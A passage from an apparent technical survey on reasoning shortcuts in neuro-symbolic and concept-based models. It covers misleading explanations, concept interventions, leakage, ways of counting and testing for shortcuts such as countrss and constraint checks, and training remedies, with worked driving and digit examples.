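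The rules protected DeepProbLog against outputs they forbid. In simulated driving, the tampering could make plain networks command "forward" and "stop" together, but DeepProbLog never did. For actions the rules permit, such as going forward or stopping, DeepProbLog was roughly as vulnerable as the plain networks.

The rules helped more on arithmetic tasks, where the model combined a digit in the image with a second number that the attacker couldn't alter. The second number limited which answers the rules would allow, so attackers mostly failed to force a particular answer. The rules usually gave much less protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

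In every case the damage was in the extractor. Corallo and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's network learned to respond to the hidden mark even when the rules blocked the attacker's chosen output. The inference layer then reasoned correctly from corrupted concepts, as it does with a shortcut. Under the simplified stop rule, the car would drive on if a tampered extractor predicted an empty road.

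## What explanations are worth when concepts or rules are wrong

A reasoning shortcut can make an explanation misleading, as Marconato and colleagues show in their survey with a case like this one. A car that has swapped the names "pedestrian" and "red light" meets a pedestrian on a road with no traffic lights. The car stops, and its display reads "stopped because of a red light". Stopping was right, and the rule does require it for a red light, but the explanation is false because the car stopped for a pedestrian.

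The explanation accurately describes the computation, but a passenger will read it as a statement about the road, which is false. With swapped names, this happens whenever exactly one of the two things is present. When both are present, the explanation names both and is true.

The shortcut that uses "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians is harder to notice, because its explanation is false only when the car stops for a pedestrian and there is no red light. If 95% of the car's stops are at red lights, someone who checks the explanations for 20 randomly chosen stops has a 36% chance of finding no false ones. Someone who does find one may mistake it for an ordinary recognition error.

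### Correcting a concept by hand

Concept-based explanations are also supposed to let people correct the model. In a concept intervention, a person overwrites a predicted concept and the model recomputes the label. For example, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) suggests that a radiologist could tell a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

Suppose the passenger in the car with swapped names sees the pedestrian and reads "red light: yes, pedestrian: no". If she first changes "red light" to "no", neither condition for stopping holds, and the car drives at the pedestrian. Once she also changes "pedestrian" to "yes", it stops again. If she had corrected "pedestrian" first, the car would have remained stopped throughout.

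If the rules are right, correcting every concept produces the right label, because the rules then apply to the true scene. Correcting only some concepts can turn a right label into a wrong one. The digit reader that reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets the right sum for 4 + 5, because 3 + 6 is also 9. If a person corrects only the first digit, the answer becomes 4 + 6 = 10.

Interventions can also mislead someone who only wants to understand the model. To find out whether the car would have stopped without a red light, the passenger could set "red light" to "no". The model would then output "go", even though the car had in fact stopped without a red light.

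Most research on interventions uses concept bottleneck models, which learn their own rules. Developers usually train them on annotated concepts, so the concept names are mostly right. Even then, interventions help people less than one might expect. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested such models with 12 doctors who diagnosed skin conditions and 104 people who played blackjack. Blackjack players who saw the model's concepts made the right move more often than players who saw only its suggestion (91% against 85% with the more accurate of two models). Players who corrected concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

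The corrections usually made the concepts more accurate, but they mostly did not improve the model's own labels, except with the less accurate blackjack model. In the skin study, only 14 of 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models did not weigh concepts as people do.

Interventions also affected trust. Blackjack players agreed with the model 87% of the time when they had intervened and 77% when they had not, without a matching gain in accuracy. Doctors agreed with the model's initial diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they intervened and 82% of those where they did not, while the model was right about 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues infer that interventions helped the doctors calibrate their trust. But the doctors chose when to intervene and may have done so when they already doubted the diagnosis.

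Correcting a model's concepts can't be expected to help when the concepts have the wrong names. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this on photographs of birds and everyday objects. The experimenters raised the scores of the concepts that annotators had marked as present, then repeated the test after shuffling which annotation went with which concept. The benefit of raising the scores depended on the names matching what the model had learned.

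### When the model also learns its rules

A model that learns its rules can get both the concepts and the rules wrong, while a model with correct, fixed rules can only get the concepts wrong. When both are wrong, the errors can offset each other, so the labels are still correct. Bortolotti and colleagues use the term joint reasoning shortcut for correct labels that come from wrong concepts, wrong learned rules, or both.

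In their main example, a model must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd (label 1) or even (label 0). The training data include every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model isn't told what the digits are or what the rule is. It can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and subtract the second from the first.

| Digits in the images | Learned concepts | Output of the learned rule | Correct label | Kind of pair in training? |
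|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | yes |
| 7 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | yes |
| 7 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 and 7 | 0 and 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 | no |

The model gets every training label right. For the 7 and the 2, its explanation would be that the digits are 1 and 0 and that their difference is 1, so both the digits and the rule are wrong. On the unseen pairs it outputs −1, which isn't a possible label.

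A model that can output only 0 or 1 may fail on the same pairs. Many concept bottleneck models use a linear layer, which adds up weighted concepts and a constant and outputs 1 if the total is positive. With two yes-or-no concepts, the totals always satisfy

total(0, 1) = total(0, 0) + total(1, 1) − total(1, 0).

Training makes the first two totals on the right negative and the third positive. The total for the unseen pair must therefore be negative, so the model outputs 0 when the correct label is 1. A more flexible layer could output either label, because no training example uses that pair.

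### What counts as learning the right thing

Without annotations, a model has no way to know what people call its concepts, so a fair standard can't require the right names. Bortolotti and colleagues propose a standard called intended semantics, which has two parts. Each learned concept must correspond to exactly one true concept, though its values may have a different code, such as "yes" for "no". The learned rules must undo any such reordering and recoding and then apply the correct rules. If P stands for the reordering, ψ for the recoding, β for the learned rules and β* for the correct ones, then

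α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination g. A model with intended semantics is therefore also right on combinations that never appeared in training. One example is a car whose first concept means "no pedestrian" and that has learned to stop when this concept is off. The car with swapped names is another example, because the stop rule treats its two concepts alike, but its explanations are true only after someone corrects the names.

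Learning the rules makes many more shortcuts possible. For the parity task with the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues give 64 shortcuts when the model receives the rule and about 100,000 when it learns the rule. Counting by hand, with a shared digit reader and all pairs in the data, gives 179 and about 58 million, respectively. But the 58 million come from only 740 ways of reading the digits. A digit reader that uses only two values leaves 21 of the 25 entries in the learned rule table unused, and each unused entry can contain either label without affecting any output.

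The guarantee for fixed rules also holds for learned rules. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies the extremality condition described earlier, every model that fits the labels perfectly has intended semantics. Digit addition has no such shortcuts when one reader handles both digits and the data include all pairs. If the reader gave 3 and 4 the same value, the model would give 3 + 3 and 4 + 3 the same label and so fail to fit the data. The reader must therefore give each digit a different value, and the data then determine the learned rule for every pair.

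### What models with learned rules do in practice

Bortolotti and colleagues compared several models on addition and on the parity task, this time with all pairs in the training data. The concept bottleneck model was trained without concept annotations. Deep Symbolic Learning uses fuzzy logic to learn concepts together with a table of rules, and a variant uses probabilistic logic instead. Self-explaining neural networks penalize concepts from which the input can't be reconstructed.

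The researchers matched each model's concepts to the true ones as closely as possible before scoring concept quality. To measure rule quality, they translated the true concepts into the model's code, fed them to the learned rules and checked the resulting labels. All scores are F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: rules | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rules |
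|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules given) | 98 | 99 | – | 99 | 43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 7 | 52 |
| Probabilistic variant | 91 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 7 | 50 |
| Self-explaining network | 97 | 80 | 75 | 99 | 49 | 53 |

On addition, the models mostly learned the right digits and rules, as the theorem predicts. On parity, their label scores were at least 90, but their rules did about as well as guessing when given the true digits. Deep Symbolic Learning and its variant used only two of the ten digit values, as in the example with 0 and 1.

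On computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, the concept bottleneck model scored 99 on labels, 19 on concepts and 1 on rules. On the BDD-OIA driving photographs, it scored 62 on labels, 43 on concepts and 42 on rules. Its label score on the photographs was low, so its concept and rule scores there partly reflect ordinary errors.

### Right concepts, wrong rules

Annotating concepts, the obvious remedy, doesn't ensure that the model learns the right rules. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the version of the parity task without even-odd pairs, then tested it on those pairs.

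| Training | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, unseen pairs | Rules, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| Labels and annotated concepts | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Labels and direct training of the rules | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| All three | 97 | 97 | 69 |

The training data contains only 75 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The other 25 have no effect on the training loss, so the learned rule can give them any label, even if the model classifies all ten digits correctly. For example, the rule "the first digit is odd and the second is even" fits the training data as well as the correct rule does.

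Training the rules directly means giving the inference layer the true digits together with their labels. This alone did not improve label predictions for unseen pairs, because the extractor still supplied wrong digits. Adding concept annotations raised the label score to 97. The rule score reached only 69 and varied widely between runs, so Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the model still lacked the intended semantics.

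Strongly correlated concepts can cause the same problem. Suppose another car is always waiting ahead when the light is red in the training scenes. A learned rule can then rely on "car ahead" instead of "red light" without making a mistake in those scenes. The explanation "stopped because of the car ahead" would describe the road correctly. But on an empty street, the model would correctly report a red light and drive through it.

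### Extra information in concept scores

An explanation can also omit the reason for a decision even when every concept it reports is correct. For example, a driving model might have only one concept, "red light", which people read as "yes" when its score is above 0.5. The extractor gives 0.9 at red lights, 0.1 on empty roads and 0.4 when there is only a pedestrian, so everyone reads the concept correctly. But the learned layer stops the car whenever the score exceeds 0.3, so the car also stops for pedestrians, even though the model has no concept for them.

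Researchers call it concept leakage when a concept's score carries information that the true concept doesn't. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the label. Leakage about the label means I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the score, C is the true concept and Y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

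When the car stops for a pedestrian, its display reads "no red light", which is true but doesn't explain the stop. If a passenger confirms this by setting the red-light score to 0, the car drives on, because that score held its only information about the pedestrian. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies these as the two main harms of leakage: a concept no longer fully accounts for its score, and changing the score can alter other information stored in it. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini and Chakraborti developed two measures of leakage and found that they strongly predict how models respond to interventions.

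Leakage and reasoning shortcuts have different causes, so they need different remedies. In this example, rounding the score to 0 or 1 before the learned layer receives it would stop the leakage. Rounding wouldn't fix the car with swapped names, whose concepts are wrong even as yes-or-no values. Annotations would correct the swapped names, but they don't necessarily prevent leakage, because a score of 0.4 already counts as a correct "no". Fixed rules do prevent the leakage here, because a probabilistic inference layer treats 0.4 as a 40% chance of a red light and can't learn another use for it.

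Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, although many researchers want to eliminate it. Annotated concepts rarely include everything that the label depends on. For instance, a strict bottleneck without the concept "scales" could not classify reptiles reliably. Some developers therefore add a side channel that passes unnamed information from the image to the label layer. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and correcting its concepts still improves its predictions. To encourage this, the proposed training also rewards correct labels after all the concepts have been corrected.

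People rarely correct all the concepts, though. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested that training method on photographs of 200 bird species. They gave models with a side channel 50 concepts each and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. A penalty for corrections that increase the loss reduced this share to 51.4%.

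These increases were small. The largest along each order averaged 0.0054 before Verghese and colleagues added the penalty and 0.0004 afterwards. But Verghese and colleagues also prove that the harm has no upper limit in general, even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. The label layer learns to combine the side channel with the model's predicted concepts, including the errors. For example, it may learn to reverse a concept whenever the side channel signals an error. If a person corrects the concept but the signal stays on, the layer reverses the corrected value.

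### Renaming concepts after training

If a model has learned the right concepts under the wrong names, a developer can rename them. The usual method is to run the model on annotated images and find the best one-to-one match between learned and true concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which two concepts have Latin names and the opposite meanings of their English counterparts. A probe, which tests what a concept responds to, reveals the mismatch, and swapping the names fixes it.

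Renaming would work just as well for the car that swaps the names of pedestrians and red lights. A few annotated scenes with only a pedestrian or only a red light would reveal the swap, and the ambulance could then safely reuse the extractor. Renaming would also help the reinforcement-learning agents described earlier that swap the names of two items they must visit, because they still tell the items apart.

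The method fails when the model has merged concepts. If "red light" activates for both red lights and pedestrians, the developer could rename it "pedestrian or red light". The car's explanations would be true but less informative. The ambulance would still be unsafe, because its rule requires telling red lights from pedestrians, and the extractor's output no longer distinguishes them.

For the stop rule with two concepts, renaming individual concepts repairs only one of the 26 shortcuts, the one that swaps the two concepts. Another four keep all the kinds of scene distinct but scramble combinations of concepts, for example by exchanging "pedestrian only" with "both". A developer could repair these with a translation table for combinations, which requires annotated examples of each scrambled combination. The other 21 merge at least two kinds of scene, so no translation can recover the difference.

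Marconato and colleagues report that models often merge concepts in practice, and the parity experiments show how much this limits renaming. Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned digits to the true ones as well as possible before calculating concept scores, but the models with learned rules still scored between 7 and 49.

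## Testing a task and a trained model for reasoning shortcuts

Label accuracy doesn't reveal a reasoning shortcut, so evaluators need other tests. Before training, they can use the rules and a description of the data to work out whether a model would have to learn the right concepts to predict the labels correctly. After training, they can compare the model's concepts with the annotations in annotated scenes, or test it on tasks where a shortcut would produce wrong labels.

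### Counting the maps that fit

Counting concept maps by hand works only for small tasks. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and a flexible extractor could map each combination to any of the 1,024, so the number of possible maps has more than 3,000 digits.

A program called countrss turns the count into a logic problem that existing solvers can handle. It first appeared in *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). It represents a concept map as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each value of a true concept and a column for each value of a learned one. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues give this matrix for the driving model that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light":

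| True value | Predicts red light | Predicts no red light | Predicts pedestrian | Predicts no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For each combination of true concepts in the training data, countrss adds the requirement that the predicted concepts lead to the correct label. The swap meets this requirement for every combination. The survey also shows a matrix that fails. It maps red lights correctly but has a 1 under "no pedestrian" in both of the last two rows, so the model never detects a pedestrian and predicts the wrong label when there is a pedestrian and no red light.

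The number of matrices that meet all the requirements is the number of maps that fit the labels. Counting the solutions of a logical formula is known as model counting, or #SAT. An exact count is feasible for small tasks. For larger ones, countrss uses ApproxMC, an approximate counter introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). ApproxMC divides the solutions at random into cells, counts the solutions in one small cell and multiplies by the number of cells. It repeats this several times and reports the median.

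The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. Counters of this kind return a number within a factor of 1 + ε of the exact count, with confidence at least 1 − δ (Yang and Meel, 2023, *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*). (The survey gives the probability as δ, which appears to be a slip.) With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a reported count of 1,800 means the true count is between 1,000 and 3,240, with at least 80% confidence. Demanding more confidence slows these counters down considerably. Yang and Meel's version reduces this slowdown and is about four times as fast as ApproxMC.

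An error of this size hardly matters when a task has millions of shortcuts, but it would be serious when checking whether one map fits or two. ApproxMC returns the exact count when the number of solutions is below a threshold, so it can still establish that only the intended map fits.

### What the count assumes about the extractor

The matrices assume that each learned concept depends on only one true concept, which is reasonable when separate networks process separate objects. Without this assumption, the matrix would need a row and a column for every combination of concept values. For the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, it would have more than four trillion entries instead of 1,764. Marconato and colleagues say that a formula of that size would be far beyond current solvers.

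The assumption makes countrss miss many shortcuts. The stop rule has 32 possible matrices, because there are two ways to pair the true concepts with the learned ones and four ways to read each of the two concepts (correctly, reversed, always "yes" or always "no"). Only the intended map and the swap fit the labels. As shown earlier, 27 maps fit when the extractor can use the whole scene. The 25 that countrss can't represent include the one in the survey's opening example, where the car uses "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights.

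The count is therefore only a lower bound for a network that sees a whole dashcam frame. If the count is positive, the labels don't determine the concepts, because a flexible network could learn any of the shortcuts counted. But a count of zero would not rule out shortcuts.

Counts for three bits show how much depends on the rule and the data. There are 384 possible matrices, from six ways to pair the bits and four ways to read each one. These are the numbers of maps that fit, including the intended one:

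| Label | All eight combinations in the data | One training example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all three bits are 1 | 6 | 48 or 336 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 24 | 192 |

In the top row, a single example leaves 48 maps if all its bits are 1 and 336 otherwise, because most maps produce at least one 0. Earlier, the odd-sum task had 65,536 fitting maps for a network that receives all the bits at once, but only one for a shared reader. An evaluator who quotes a count should therefore say which kind of extractor the count applies to.

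The evaluator must also know which combinations of concepts occur in the training data. This can be difficult if nobody has annotated them, and assuming that more combinations occur than really do makes a task look safer than it is. For example, someone who assumed that MNIST-EvenOdd contained every pair of digits would find no shortcuts for a shared reader, but there are 35.

### Checking whether only one map fits

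Takemura and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether the intended map is the only one that satisfies the rules. They treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which every variable must be given a value without breaking any constraint. The variables are the network's outputs and the values are concept names. In digit tasks, each output stands for the images that the network treats as one digit. He and Li used a problem of the same form to decide whether a task is learnable, and they also suggest giving it to a standard solver.

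In Takemura and colleagues' four-symbol example from earlier, the outputs n₀ to n₃ should get the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the constraints are n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. If each value may be used only once, choosing n₀ determines n₃ and leaves two values for n₁ and n₂, in either order. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 maps:

| n₀ | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Still valid if n₁ = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes (intended) |
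| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Fixing n₁ = 1 leaves two maps. Takemura and colleagues give four when they introduce the example, but get two when they work through it in their appendix. Four is correct if outputs may share a value. Then n₀ and n₁ can each take any of four values, so 16 maps are valid, and fixing n₁ leaves four.

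A quick test is to swap two values in the intended map and see whether the constraints still hold, although the clock example showed earlier that this test is inconclusive. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if no such swap turns one valid map into another. The example in the table isn't discriminative, since swapping 1 and 2 in the intended map gives the second row. For ten digits, the test requires only 45 swaps, while there are more than 3.6 million one-to-one maps.

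Takemura and colleagues get a conclusive answer by using answer set programming, in which a programmer specifies the candidates and which ones to reject, and a solver lists the rest. For the example above, the program assigns one value to each output, then rejects the intended map and any map that breaks either sum. Any map that remains is a shortcut. The procedure first checks that the intended map obeys the constraints, so if no other map remains, the intended map is the only one that fits.

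A shortcut is quick to verify once a solver has found it, but confirming that there are none may require searching an enormous number of maps. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula (model counting). These are worst-case results, and many practical tasks are much easier.

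### Repairing a task, and results on eight benchmarks

When the check finds a shortcut, the evaluator can add a constraint that excludes it. Takemura and colleagues' greedy repair picks an output on which the shortcut and the intended map differ, fixes that output to its intended value, and reruns the check. In the example above, fixing n₁ = 1 and then n₀ = 0 leaves only the intended map. In practice, somebody fixes a value by telling the model what one of its outputs should be called.

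Each round removes at least one shortcut, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of shortcuts. The result may include more constraints than necessary. Takemura and colleagues prove that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard when the evaluator must choose from a list of constraints that can each fix several outputs.

Both procedures were tested on eight tasks from the benchmark suite. The solver stopped after 10,000 maps and took less than 0.6 seconds per task.

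| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any map | Shortcuts, one-to-one maps only | Outputs fixed by greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
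| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |

The 35 shortcuts for MNIST-EvenOdd agree with the earlier count by hand. The project page for *rsbench* still gives 49.

The column for one-to-one maps shows that checking only those maps can be misleading. MNIST-Half, the four-sum task on which NeurASP apparently learned a shortcut in all ten runs, has no one-to-one shortcuts, so it would pass the restricted check. It has two shortcuts if different digits can map to the same one. The shortcut described earlier maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and the other maps 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 1 and 2, respectively. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the restricted check finds only one of the 35 shortcuts. It can't be the one DeepProbLog learned in its best run, because that shortcut used only three digits and so wasn't one-to-one.

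Takemura and colleagues argue that considering only one-to-one maps loses nothing when the intended map is the only valid one. This is true if no other map of any kind is valid, but searching only one-to-one maps can't establish that. Their software also supports the wider search, which is the better choice because trained models often merge concepts.

The numbers for the last four tasks also need caution. Takemura and colleagues used two to eight invented examples per task instead of the real training data, and they cut the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to 8. Fewer examples impose fewer constraints, so more maps fit. A count of zero would have ruled out shortcuts in the full data for the same concepts, because adding data can't create shortcuts. But the count for BDD-OIA was above 10,000, and it's unknown how many of those shortcuts would remain with all 16,000 or so training frames. Greedy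 repair had to fix all 21 outputs for BDD-OIA, so the eight invented examples can't have done much to constrain how the outputs relate to one another.

The two failures are puzzling because the experiments allowed 100 rounds, more than enough to remove every shortcut. Each round fixes a free output to its intended value, so all the outputs would be fixed after at most 21 rounds for SDD-OIA or 8 for CLE4EVR. Takemura and colleagues attribute the SDD-OIA failure partly to the difficulty of finding a minimal repair, but greedy repair doesn't look for a minimal one. The software may have differed from the published procedure.

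### Comparing a trained model's concepts with the scene

A task with shortcuts doesn't always produce a model that has learned one. The most direct way to find out is to annotate the concepts in some test scenes and compare them with the model's predictions. Suppose an evaluator annotates 1,000 dashcam images: 400 with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, 450 with only a red light, 100 with only a pedestrian and 50 with both. Three models that label all of them correctly could get very different results:

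| Model | Correct labels | Correct concept combinations | Collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Names swapped | 100% | 45% | 0 |
| "Red light" for both | 100% | 85% | 0.5 |

Accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. The model in the last row never detects a pedestrian, but it is right about whether one is present in 85% of the images. Its F1 score for "pedestrian present" would be zero, so evaluators should report scores for each concept as well as an average.

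A confusion matrix shows what the model predicts for each true combination of concepts. For the last model, it would list all 100 scenes with only a pedestrian, and all 50 with both a pedestrian and a red light, under "red light only". A sign of a shortcut is that the confused combinations share a label, here "stop", whereas ordinary recognition errors also confuse combinations with different labels. With 21 concepts, a matrix of all combinations would have more than two million rows. An evaluator can instead compare pairs of concepts, such as by checking how often the model predicts "red light" when there is a pedestrian and no red light.

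The collapse score measures how much a model merges concepts. In the survey's notation,

Cls = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of true concept combinations and p is the number of different combinations that the model predicts at least once. In the example, m is 4. The model that uses "red light" for both predicts only "neither" and "red light only", so p is 2 and the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A digit reader that uses only three of the ten digits scores 0.7.

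Swapping concepts doesn't change p, so collapse can't detect it. A model that classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 has a collapse of zero, the same as a model that classifies every bit correctly. If the label is the XOR of two bits, the model that swaps them still predicts every label correctly, even though it misclassifies every bit.

The formula is also sensitive to stray errors. If the car that merges the two concepts predicted "pedestrian only" in one image and "both" in another, p would rise to 4 and the score would drop to zero. Ignoring combinations that make up less than, say, 1% of predictions would make the score more robust.

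Marconato and colleagues list collapse among the metrics that require annotated concepts, but the formula needs only the number of combinations that actually occur, because p comes from the model's predictions. Anyone who knows that a test set contains all ten digits can therefore tell, without annotating any images, that a reader that outputs only three of them has merged some.

### Using new labels to test old concepts

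A shortcut fits the labels of the training task but may not fit those of another task that uses the same concepts. An evaluator can therefore test for shortcuts by using combinations of concepts that were missing from training or by changing the rules.

MNIST-EvenOdd is a good case for testing a model on new combinations. The suite includes 5,040 test examples of sums that never occur in training. All 35 shortcuts give the wrong answer for 0 + 1, so a model that reads each digit consistently, fits every training sum and gets 0 + 1 right must be reading all ten digits correctly. The evaluator needs labels only for the new sums. Testing new combinations doesn't help with the stop rule when the training data already include all four combinations.

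In that case the evaluator can change the rule. Write β₂ for the new rule. A model with concept map α passes the test if

β₂(α(g)) = β₂(g) for every true combination g in the test scenes.

Under the simplified emergency rule, the ambulance stops only for pedestrians. As counted earlier, four of the 27 maps that fit the ordinary stop rule also give the right action under this one. One is the correct map, and the other three are shortcuts. They confuse "pedestrian only" with "pedestrian and red light", but still pass because the ambulance must stop in both cases. Testing with the rule "stop if and only if there is a red light" would catch all three.

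An evaluator can work this out in advance by running the constraint check on the old and new rules together. If only the intended map satisfies both, a model that gets every label right under both rules has the right concepts, provided the assumptions behind the earlier guarantee hold. If other maps also satisfy both, the solver lists them, and the evaluator can design another test to exclude them.

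New labels don't always take less work to collect than concept annotations. An annotator deciding whether the ambulance should stop in an emergency has to look for pedestrians in each image, which amounts to annotating that concept. SDD-OIA avoids this work because its scenes are computer-generated, so their contents are already known.

A drop in accuracy under new rules can also come from ordinary recognition errors, especially if the test images differ from the training images. Testing the old and new rules on the same images helps distinguish these errors from shortcuts. If the model still chooses the right action under the old rule but fails under the new one, a shortcut is the likely cause.

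### Choosing tests when annotations are scarce

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| countrss | The rules and the concept combinations in the training data | Learned concepts that depend on several true ones |
| Constraint check | The same, plus the intended name of each output | Merged concepts, if the search is limited to one-to-one maps |
| Concept accuracy and confusion matrix | Annotated scenes | Errors in kinds of scene that nobody annotated |
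| Collapse score | The number of true combinations in the test data | Swapped names |
| New combinations | New scenes and their labels | Shortcuts that also fit the new labels |
| Changed rules | A replaceable rule set and correct labels under the new rules | Shortcuts that fit both sets of rules |

The constraint check can reduce annotation by showing which annotations would be most informative. Takemura and colleagues suggest listing the maps that still fit, finding the output on which they disagree most, and asking a person for its true value. If k shortcuts are possible and each answer can take r values, identifying the intended map takes at least log(k + 1)/log r answers, rounded up. The four-output example needs at least two answers, and two are enough because n₀ = 0 leaves two maps and n₁ = 1 then leaves one.

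The same reasoning works for testing a trained model. If a model with a shared reader gets every training sum right on MNIST-EvenOdd, its reading of any one even digit determines its readings of the other four, and the same is true of the odd digits. An evaluator can therefore check all ten digits by checking how the model reads one 8 and one 9. This assumes the model reads all 8s alike and all 9s alike, so a careful evaluator would check several of each, in different handwriting.

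An evaluator can reach some firm conclusions without concept annotations. If the task has no shortcuts for the model's architecture and the model fits the labels perfectly, its concepts are right under the conditions given earlier. If the model predicts fewer combinations of concepts than the data contain, it has merged some of them. Marconato and colleagues also suggest training several models and checking whether they agree on the concepts. Disagreement suggests that at least one model is wrong, but models can also agree on wrong concepts.

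To detect the swap of "pedestrian" and "red light", however, the evaluator needs a few annotated scenes that contain only one of the two. In a real driving dataset, the annotated scenes should cover every concept under varied conditions, because a network that sees the whole frame may name a concept correctly by day but wrongly at night.

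## Changing the training to remove reasoning shortcuts

A developer can address the causes of reasoning shortcuts by changing the rules, the training objective or the network. Adding combinations of concepts that are missing from the training data also helps. Several remedies work well on handwritten digits, but none has come close to solving the problem on BDD-OIA, the dataset of real driving scenes.

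The addition task from earlier is small enough to check a remedy's effect by hand. Its two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, leave 60 possible maps for a shared reader, because the 9 can be split in ten ways and the 5 in six.

### More rules and more tasks

The stop rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so a model can swap their names and still satisfy it. Another rule can prevent this swap. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights can't occur together. Given an image of a pedestrian at a green light, a model with swapped names would label both a red light and a green light, which the new rule forbids.

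The model can still make the swap if it never predicts a green light. Suppose each of the three outputs depends on a different true concept, and the data include every combination except red with green. Eight maps then fit the labels without the new rule, and three fit with it. One of the three is the intended map. The other two never predict a green light, and one of them also swaps the other two names. For an extractor that takes the whole frame as input, the new rule reduces the number of maps from 5,184 to 1,024.

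The rule also needs scenes with both a green light and a pedestrian. The BDD-OIA rules described earlier don't allow that combination, so the swap would still be possible under them. Somebody has to notice such details, and some rules, such as those of addition, can't be changed. Marconato and colleagues list no experiments that measure the effect of added rules.

Training the model on several tasks that use the same concepts is often easier. Marconato and colleagues prove in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that this is equivalent to training on one task with all the rules combined. A concept map must then give the correct label for every task and every combination of concepts in the data.

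In the tiny addition task, a second label could indicate whether the first digit is greater than the second. The label would be "no" for the pair 4, 5 and "yes" for the pair 3, 2. Five of the ten ways to split 9 put the smaller value first, and three of the six ways to split 5 put the larger value first, so 5 × 3 = 15 maps remain. One is correct and the other 14 are shortcuts, including the one that maps 4, 5, 3 and 2 to 3, 6, 4 and 1.

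If the second label is the product instead, the four maps counted earlier remain, because order doesn't affect sums or products. The model can swap 4 with 5, swap 2 with 3, do both, or do neither.

The survey's claim that only the intended map remains does not hold for the tiny task. No digit appears in both pairs, so swapping the two digits within a pair leaves every sum and product unchanged. The claim would hold if the pairs shared digits, as they do in an experiment from the 2023 paper with the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. There, swapping 0 and 1 leaves the sum and product of the first pair unchanged but changes the product for the pair 1 and 3 from 3 to zero. In the tiny task, supplying the comparison as well as the sum and the product would leave only the intended map.

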